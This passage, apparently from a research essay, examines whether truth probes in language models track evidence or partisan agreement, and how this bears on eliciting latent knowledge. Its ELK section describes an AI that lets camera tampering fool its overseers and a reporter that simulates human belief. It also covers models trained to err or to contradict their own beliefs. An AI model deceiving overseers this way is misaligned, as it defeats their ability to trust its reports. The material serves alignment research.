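and read the truth probe again. If partisan agreement was contaminating the readings, b2 in the crossed regression should shrink while b1 stays about the same. If the probe was following only agreement, removing it should leave almost nothing. An evidence-following probe should be unaffected.

A small angle between a truth probe and a political direction isn't proof of conflation, because the political direction may itself contain some truth. Suppose again that truth and agreement lie on separate axes, so that h = (t, a), where t is 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, and a is 1 for left-coded claims and −1 for right-coded ones. The truth probe is w = (1, 0), which ignores agreement. We can calculate a political direction by subtracting the average activation of right-coded claims from that of left-coded ones. In the unbalanced set, where 80% of left-coded claims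 and 20% of right-coded claims are true, the left and right averages are (0.6, 1) and (−0.6, −1), so the direction is (1.2, 2). Its cosine with the truth probe is 0.51, an angle of about 59 degrees. This would look like strong overlap, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, but it comes from the imbalance in the data.

Removing it does real damage:

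| Claim | Score before removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|
| True, left-coded | 1 | 0.29 |
| True, right-coded | 1 | 1.18 |
| False, left-coded | −1 | −1.18 |
| False, right-coded | −1 | −0.29 |

The probe had no partisan bias before the political direction was removed, and now it favours the right. With a balanced set, the political direction would be (0, 2), perpendicular to the truth direction, so removing it would not change the probe.

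A truth probe can still conflate accuracy with partisan agreement when it is perpendicular to a political direction. Suppose a researcher derives the political direction (0, 1) from lawmakers' names or tweets, but left-coded claims differ from equally accurate right-coded claims by (0.5, 1). The truth probe (1, 0) is perpendicular to the political direction, yet it scores the left-coded claims 0.5 higher. The direction that represents who is speaking may differ from the one that represents which side endorses a claim, so researchers should derive the political direction from claims like the ones in the test.

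Removal at the same layer can't reveal this bias, because the new score is

w · h′ = w · h − (h · u)(w · u),

and w · u is zero when the directions are perpendicular. No reading can change, however biased the probe is. The researcher would have to remove the political direction at an earlier layer and let the model process the altered activations before reading the probe.

Tam's results also suggest that a single direction doesn't capture all of a model's partisan slant. At layer 18, the difference between the two parties' average activations separated their tweets with an AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.945 for the trained probe. She takes this as a sign that the model represents partisanship in several dimensions. When she removed the trained direction while the model was completing sentences, some completions became neutral, but others kept a lean. The model still completed a sentence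 about Medicare for All with a conservative-sounding criticism, and one about repealing Obamacare with a warning of a public health crisis.

Tam suggests that the lean may be spread through the model's weights, that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may rebuild what she removed. A more thorough test would keep finding and removing political directions until no linear probe could distinguish the parties, and would check that the truth probe still worked on ordinary facts.

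The angle can also change with the prompt. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the conservative-to-liberal axis in Llama 3.1 8B was almost perpendicular to the bad-to-good axis when the model had no persona. The cosine rose to 0.39 under the liberal persona and fell to −0.47 under the conservative one. These axes came from word pairs, but a right angle between political and truth directions could change with the prompt in the same way.

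### Reading the same claim in several places

The persona experiments did not establish whether a political role changes the model's assessment of a claim or only its upcoming answer. A researcher could test this by taking the crossed set of claims and recording the probe readings at the end of each claim and again just before the reply, with a liberal persona, a conservative persona and no persona. If the persona affects only the upcoming answer, the gap between personas should be much larger just before the reply. If it changes the assessment, a clear gap should also appear at the end of the claim. A probe that tracks only the evidence should show no gap at either position on settled claims.

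Running this test with the persona instruction both before and after the claim would make it stronger. An instruction that comes after the claim can't affect the activations over the claim, so any gap just before the reply must arise later. If the gap is equally large when the instruction comes first, the persona probably has little effect on how the model processes the claim. A larger gap would suggest that it does have an effect.

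The comparison also needs an apolitical instruction, because an empty prompt isn't a perfect baseline. When Kozlowski and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a helpful AI assistant, the correlation between words' positions on the liberal and good axes rose from 0.02 to 0.21, though the political personas had much larger effects.

The choice of layer matters as well as the position. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 12, Llama 3.1 8B still seems to be shifting from representing whether a sentence is negated to representing whether it is true. Researchers should choose the layer using ordinary facts, as Kozlowski and colleagues did, because choosing the one with the largest partisan gap would exaggerate the result. They should also report the probe's readings on contested claims at neighbouring layers.

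### Training on text that contradicts the evidence

None of these tests controls the model's training text. A researcher who controls part of that text can make its slant contradict the evidence, then check which of the two the probe's readings match.

One version would further train three copies of a base model on the same topics, one with left-slanted text, one with right-slanted text and one with a balanced mixture. If textual slant drives the probe readings, true right-coded claims, such as the one about coal and nuclear power, should get lower readings in the copy trained on left-slanted text, and true left-coded claims should get lower readings in the copy trained on right-slanted text. If the readings follow the evidence, they should change little on settled claims.

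Experiments that implanted false facts have shown that one-sided documents can move a probe's readings. Political text usually contains both a claim and its denial, so a new experiment should vary the share of assertions, for instance from 50% to 80% and 95%, while keeping the evidence in the documents the same. If the readings rise with that share, repetition affects them independently of the evidence.

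Experiments could start with the partisan collections that Kozlowski and colleagues assembled. They matched the amount of text on each side by year for news and by month for podcasts and campaign emails, which reduces the chance that the collections differ simply because they cover different events. But 69 million tokens per side is far too little to train a capable language model from scratch, though it may be enough to further train an existing one.

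Expert consensus is harder to separate from evidence, because on real topics specialists usually agree when the evidence is strong. A researcher could avoid this problem by training a model on documents about hundreds of policies in imaginary countries. For each policy, the researcher would decide randomly and independently whether the published statistics support a claim about it, whether most specialists endorse the claim, and whether most commentators assert it. A regression on all three factors would then show how much each affects the probe's reading.

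This is the only design here that lets the researcher set evidence, consensus and slant independently. Its weakness is that it is unrealistic, because nobody has loyalties over a rent subsidy in an imaginary country. The model must also be able to draw the right conclusion from the statistics, and the researcher should confirm this by asking it directly.

A small experiment by Canavan and colleagues suggests that expert opinion can interfere with identifying correct answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and added a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than 2. One professor's opinion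 isn't a consensus, and an opinion in the prompt may work differently from one the model learned in training. Still, the same test would be easy to run on political claims with a sentence about what most economists think.

### Comparing one model with another

A probe can also succeed by detecting something any model could detect about a claim, such as which party usually makes it. One way to check this is to see whether probing another model's activations works equally well.

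In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have private information about their own answers to factual and mathematical questions. They gave each question to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B and saved the activations at the question's last token. They then trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. If a model has private information, its own activations should predict this better.

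On the full test sets, a model's own activations mostly didn't predict its success better than another model's activations did. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe on Gemma's activations could predict Llama's success fairly well just by predicting Gemma's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On factual questions, a model's own activations now worked better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but they still had no advantage on mathematics.

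None of the questions was politically contested, and the probes predicted whether a model would succeed, not whether a statement was true. But the method would also work on contested claims. Researchers could train two probes to predict Llama's answers, one on Llama's activations and one on Gemma's, and test them on claims where the two models answer differently. If Gemma's activations work as well as Llama's, the probes are probably detecting a property of the claims themselves. If Llama's work better, the Llama probe is detecting something specific to Llama. That could be Llama's own slant, so the comparison can't separate slant from evidence unless the claims also have accuracy labels.

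Agreement between models isn't a sign of truth either, because the models may share a slant. Ceron and her co-authors found that the training datasets they studied contain similar positions across policy areas.

### Correctness and the model's own judgement

A truth probe might also follow the model's own opinion of an answer. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) crossed this opinion with correctness in four chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and questions about film actors.

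For each question, Lu sampled eight answers and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. In a separate message, he asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept only pairs in which the model's probability of "yes" was at least 70% or at most 30% for each answer. In one example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then gives an 86% probability that it is right. Lu took the activations from the end of the answer, before the model saw the question about its belief.

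| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

If each letter stands for the average activation in its group, the two directions are

correctness = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

self-judgement = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)].

Group A contains correct answers that the model endorses, and group D contains wrong answers that it rejects. A probe trained mainly on these two groups therefore mixes correctness with the model's own judgement. Groups B (correct answers that the model rejects) and C (wrong answers that it endorses) can separate the two. A probe that follows correctness should score B above C, and one that follows the model's judgement should do the reverse.

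Lu trained directions on one subject and tested them on groups B and C from the other. With four models and two subjects, there were eight tests:

| Direction | What it should rank higher | AUROC across the eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judgement | Answers the model endorses | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| Correctness | Correct answers | 0.17 to 0.44 |

Even a mass-mean probe fitted only to correctness labels tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.87. The correctness direction's AUROC also stayed below 0.5 in all 16 tests on general knowledge questions and on TruthfulQA.

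The direction was designed to cancel out self-judgement, so it is odd that it does worse than chance. In groups B and C, the model rejects every correct answer, so an AUROC below 0.5 means the direction tends to follow the model's judgement. This is possibly because two categories, endorsed and rejected, don't capture all of that judgement. Among the answers it endorses, the model is probably more confident in the correct ones, so comparing A with C may still pick up confidence.

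As with the implanted facts, this is a failure only if the probe is meant to track the truth rather than the model's beliefs. Lu selected cases in which the model was confident, including many where it was wrong, so the results don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

Lu's result is a reason to add the model's own verdict to the crossed regression, although Lu tested no political claims. Llama 3.1 8B tends to endorse liberal-side claims when it has no persona. If b2 falls to zero once the regression includes those verdicts, the probe's lean matches the lean in the model's judgements. If b2 stays large, the probe has a partisan lean that is absent from the model's answers, and asking the model would be safer than trusting the probe.

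### What exists for political claims

Parts of most of these designs already exist for political text, but several of the studies never applied a truth probe to it.

| Design | Closest study | Political claims or text? | Main missing piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy crossed with side | Canavan and colleagues | Yes | Readings for all four groups, and a check of what the model knows |
| Loaded wording | Jakob and colleagues | Yes | Probe readings instead of the models' answers |
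| Political direction | Kim and colleagues; Tam | Yes | A truth probe read before and after removal |
| Several positions and personas | Kozlowski and colleagues | Yes | Readings at the end of the claim, and accuracy labels |
| Slanted training text | Kozlowski and colleagues | Yes | A language model trained on the text, and a truth probe |
| Another model's activations | Ashuach and colleagues | No | Contested claims |
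| The model's own judgement | Lu | No | Contested claims |

The balanced set of claims should come first, because most of the other experiments depend on it. Without its accuracy labels, researchers who change the wording, persona or training text can tell that a probe's reading moved, but not whether it moved towards the right answer. Building the set would require specialists and opinion surveys more than computing power, and researchers could reuse it for every new model.

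## What follows for eliciting a model's knowledge on disputed questions?

A balanced set of claims would show whether a probe follows the evidence on questions that people have already settled. Many researchers also want to find out what a model knows about questions they can't settle themselves. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used a thought experiment about a diamond to explain why that is hard.

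An AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others let a thief swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as reassuring. The AI must represent the tampering somewhere, since otherwise it couldn't predict what the tampered camera will show.

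To get at that knowledge, developers could add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the AI's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The direct translator puts what the AI represents into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the planned actions.

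A reporter that says what the model knows and a human simulator, which says what a person would believe, have the same training loss. They give different answers only when sensor tampering fools people. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator because it copies them. A truth probe is a very simple reporter, and a probe that follows common belief is a crude human simulator.

### Several humans to imitate

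On a disputed question, a model could imitate any of several human answers, and labellers disagree about which labels are mistakes. This differs from the setting of Christiano and colleagues, who could treat "what a human would believe" as a single answer.

Suppose the training data includes 100 settled political claims, and half the claims on each side are true. Every Democrat accepts the left-coded claims and rejects the right-coded ones, and every Republican does the reverse. The model represents all 100 correctly. The table shows how often each reporter matches the labels.

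| Source of the labels | Direct translator | Democrat simulator | Republican simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Republicans | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| A random member of a balanced panel | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Strong evidence, such as court records | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Recruiting labellers from both parties means that training no longer rewards imitating either one, but it still doesn't reward translating. A reporter that learned only that people disagree, and so gave all 100 claims a 50% chance, would have a lower training loss than any of the three confident reporters.

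Labels based on strong evidence favour the translator over both partisans, but they exist only for settled claims. A reporter that simulates the specialists who assessed the evidence would also match these labels perfectly.

Political questions are in one way easier than the vault example, because people have already worked out whether fraud decided the 2020 election, whereas the vault's AI might exploit physics that no person understands. On settled claims, a simulator of well-informed specialists is nearly as useful as a translator of the model's own knowledge. The difference would matter if a future model inferred something that specialists haven't, such as whether the death penalty deters murder.

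Christiano and colleagues also limited their problem to clear failures, in which the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer and knows that it is wrong. A model that answers that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election could meet all three conditions. Their problem doesn't cover value claims, because nobody can show that an answer about, for example, the morality of abortion is unambiguously wrong.

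One possible remedy is to penalise reporters that are useful for predicting people. This might fail because, as the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* notes, a human simulator could be disguised so thoroughly that it didn't help with the prediction tasks. A linear probe has much less room for disguise. Political claims raise another problem. Accurate readings also help predict Democrats' answers wherever Democrats are right, so the penalty would fall on accuracy too.

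### Can researchers list the candidates?

Burns (2022), in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, agreed that a search for logically consistent features might find "what a human would say" instead of what the model believes. He guessed that the models of the time had only the feature for what a human would say. He proposed finding all the truth-like features and then working out which one represents the model's belief.

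Burns thought the list of candidates would be short. A model reading a random question might benefit from representing whether an answer is true and whether people would believe it is, but it would rarely benefit from representing whether Bill Gates would. He expected one to three bits of information to identify the right candidate from among two to eight, and he thought that even needing ten bits, for 1,024 candidates, probably wouldn't be very different.

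He suggested finding one feature with a low CCS loss, then another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. To tell which feature represents human opinion and which represents the model's belief, researchers would test them on questions that only a superhuman model can answer. The feature for human opinion should give probabilities of about 50%, while the feature for the model's belief should give probabilities near 0% or 100%.

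In *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, Huben (2022) doubted that the list of truth-like features would be short. Huben argued that language models are good at role-play, so they might have hundreds of these features, including one for what an anarcho-syndicalist would consider true and another for a bland liberal. The features would disagree in overlapping ways, and the majority might be wrong. Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might produce a stronger signal, but wanted to see this tested. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with Huben, and expect models to represent the beliefs of cultures and famous people as well as political groups.

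Burns has a good answer about the number of candidates. If researchers have settled claims on which the candidates disagree, each well-chosen claim can halve the list, so nine could be enough for 500 candidates. Partisan beliefs also cluster, so a few directions may cover many ideologies. And a model that can play an anarcho-syndicalist on request needn't compute that character's opinion whenever it reads a sentence about rents. Christiano agreed in a comment on Burns's post that rival features wouldn't be a big problem if truth has a very simple representation, such as a linear direction, because answers calculated to look true would be far more complicated. But partisan agreement could also have a linear direction.

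Huben and Farquhar's argument is strongest for political text, where knowing a writer's side helps a model predict the next sentence even if the writer never names a party. Testing on settled claims can rule out candidate features that track partisan views, but not one that tracks what the people who labelled those claims believe.

The search itself could also go wrong, because truth and agreement are correlated. As before, let t (truth) and a (agreement among Democrats) each be 1 or −1. If the two match on 90% of claims and each is 1 half the time, their correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose the search finds agreement first. The part of truth that is uncorrelated with it is

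t − 0.8a.

This has the same sign as t for every claim, so the search would recover truth, though the signal is only 0.2 where truth and agreement match and 1.8 where they differ. But if both features have the same scale, principal component analysis would first find the mixture t + a. The uncorrelated remainder is then t − a, which is zero for 90% of claims. A probe can't classify those claims confidently, so the remainder would probably fail the CCS test. The list would then contain only the mixture, not the two separate features researchers wanted.

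Burns's way of choosing among candidate features also works badly for politics, because partisans are often confident about questions that nobody has settled. In a current model, a reading near 50% on the death penalty would be a better sign of knowledge than a confident reading. But a superhuman model might have found the answer, and then the confident reading could be right. Researchers would therefore have to know how much the model knows before they could choose the feature used to measure its knowledge.

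None of these arguments included a count of the truth-like features in an actual model. Burns's approach seems able to eliminate crude partisan features, but it gives researchers no way to eliminate a feature that simulates how their own best-informed labellers would answer current questions.

### Models that err when Bob is mentioned

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a controlled version of the problem. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. For example, Bob's training labels counted a city as being in the Northern Hemisphere if it was east of Greenwich, and counted a sum as correct if its first digit was one too high. They altered eight base models on each of 12 datasets, none of them political, which produced 96 models.

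They trained probes on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's output were the same, then tested them on prompts with Bob, where the two could differ. The share of the performance gap that a probe recovered was

(probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor came from a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling from a probe trained on correct answers with Alice. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap between them, and 75% when the probe was trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones. In the second case, the AUROC was 0.53 for the floor, 0.87 for the ceiling and 0.79 for the probe.

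The middle layers usually still contained the correct answer even when the model was about to give Bob's wrong one, which gives some hope that a partisan persona leaves a model's knowledge intact. Probes in later layers sometimes matched Bob's answer instead, which is another reason to distrust readings taken near the model's output.

CCS rarely followed Bob's answers, but it was less accurate overall. It recovered 54% of the gap on hard questions when fitted to Alice's easy ones, and only 15% when fitted to all the data, including Bob's. Adding questions that people can't label made it worse, even though it needs no labels and so should have had an advantage on them.

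The political case is harder for two reasons. Mallen and colleagues had correctly labelled questions of the same kind as the test questions, but on an unsettled political question there may be no separate correct answer for a probe to recover. They also added Bob's mistakes late, to models that had already learned from ordinary text, and mostly by training a small set of extra weights. Retraining all the weights instead reduced logistic regression's recovery from 68% to 63%. A political slant in the original training text is there from the start.

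*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the experiments on recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. Cooney's more recent results are less encouraging, especially for models trained to contradict their own beliefs.

### Four standards for a belief

Even if a probe recovers something that does not appear in the model's answers, researchers need a reason to call it a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, which can each be met to a degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The table applies them to the false claim that rent control has improved the supply of affordable housing in New York.

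| Standard | What a belief-like reading should do | Could a probe for agreement among Democrats pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Be low for this claim and correct for other settled claims from both sides | Only if the test leaves out claims like this one |
| Coherence | Be high for the negation and unchanged by rewording | Mostly |
| Uniformity | Come from the same direction that works for cities and translations | Yes, if Democrats are right about cities and translations |
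| Use | Affect the model's answers to questions that depend on the claim | Yes, at least when the model writes for Democrats |

Researchers can test accuracy only on questions whose answers they know and expect the model to know. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with sentences about rain rather than monetary policy. They would leave "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" out of a test of accuracy. For questions whose answers the model can't know, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, they suggest checking that it isn't confident. The same check would suit questions about the death penalty, at least for current models.

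Coherence also covers combinations of claims. If the reading for the rent control claim is 20%, the reading for that claim joined by "and" to any other should be at most 20%. Researchers can use this test on every contested claim because it needs no labels, but a probe that tracks agreement with either party could also pass much of it.

If a model represents truth the same way across subjects, a property called uniformity, that would justify training a probe on statements about cities and using it on statements about housing policy. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark had found different truth directions even for closely related kinds of statement. Later results on whether probes transfer between subjects are mixed. Even if uniformity held perfectly, a probe could still be detecting partisan agreement instead of truth.

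To test whether the model uses the representation as a belief about housing, a researcher could shift the activations for the rent control claim towards "true" and ask the model to predict what will happen to housing in a city that adopts the policy. If the model then predicts better outcomes for tenants, it is using the representation this way. Asking the model to write a campaign speech for Democrats would be a poor test, because it needs to know what Democrats think to do that, regardless of what it represents as true.

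The four standards say nothing about how beliefs should change over time, which matters for personas. The usual Bayesian rule is

new probability of a claim = old probability of the claim, given the evidence just learned.

A persona instruction supplies no evidence, so if a probe's readings should change only in response to evidence, the instruction should not change them. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to require this stability, though they think some of it may be reasonable within a conversation. If it is required, the shifts between political personas count against calling those readings the model's beliefs.

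### What a probe can be used for

Truth probes are a reasonable way to check whether a model knows a settled fact, if they have first passed a test on settled claims from both political sides. If a chat model denies that coal power kills more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, a high probe reading on that claim would suggest that the activations contain the right answer and that something later in the process overrides it. A low reading is less informative, because the model may not have learned the fact or the probe may have failed to find it.

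A probe can help with such checks even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers. As Mallen and colleagues point out, its errors only need to differ from those of other sources. Suppose the probe and the answers are each right about 80% of claims. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of claims and are right about 94% of those:

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94.

If the readings and answers are wrong on exactly the same claims, their agreement leaves the figure at 80%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two leaned the same way on contested claims, so researchers shouldn't assume that their errors are independent.

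Comparing readings across personas is the best supported of the three uses. It needs no accuracy labels, and a repeatable difference shows that the persona instruction affects the activations the probe reads. It could help a developer find the topics on which a model adapts most to its user's politics. It can't show which persona's reading is right, and a model whose readings match across personas could be wrong under both.

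The evidence from probes falls well short of showing what a model "really thinks" about a disputed question. A value claim has no correct reading. For an unsettled empirical claim, a reading of 80% could reflect the model's real assessment, the slant of its training text, a guess about the user or the probe's failure to transfer to such claims. No published test separates these explanations for political claims. It would therefore be premature for journalists to report that a probe has revealed a model's secret politics, or for a developer to claim that a probe has shown its model to be neutral.

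### Asking smaller questions

Researchers can often avoid asking a model for a verdict on a disputed question. The claim "Raising the minimum wage is bad for workers" combines several empirical questions with a judgement about whose gains and losses matter most. Researchers could instead ask how many people earn less than the proposed minimum, what particular studies estimated, and how employment changed in places that raised their minimum wage. These questions are closer to the concrete, unambiguous ones that Christiano and colleagues had in mind, and people can check many of the answers against statistics.

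A probe is often unnecessary for those questions, because a researcher can ask the model for a figure and a source and look them up. A probe is more useful if there is reason to think the model is concealing an answer, and even then the researcher can test the probe on figures that are already known.

The choice of questions can still be slanted. Someone who asks only about lost jobs will get a different picture from someone who asks only about higher pay, even if every answer is correct. As with labelling, people from both sides should help choose the questions before anyone sees the answers.

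Forecasts have an advantage that labels lack, because neither party decides what happens. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how economists get people to report honest probabilities. They pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't, where x is the reported probability. If the person's real probability is q, the expected payment is

1 − q(1 − q) − (x − q)²,

which is highest when x = q. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can use the same formula to grade forecasts after the event. If certain events happen 60% of the time, a probe that gives them 90% loses an average of (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 per forecast compared with one that gives them 60%. It would take roughly 40 independent forecasts for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

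In practice it would take more, because forecasts about the same economy aren't independent. The events must also happen after the model's training text ends, so that the model can't have read about them. Forecasts can still be slanted, though. Graham found that partisan differences in economic predictions weren't just exaggeration, so the predictions in a model's training text are probably slanted too. Grading the forecasts would reveal that slant where it makes them less accurate.

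A good forecasting record doesn't settle a causal dispute either. Employment could rise after a minimum wage increase because the whole economy was growing, so researchers would also need forecasts for similar places that left the wage alone. Even if a model predicted employment perfectly in both kinds of places, two people could accept every forecast and still disagree about how many lost jobs a pay rise is worth.
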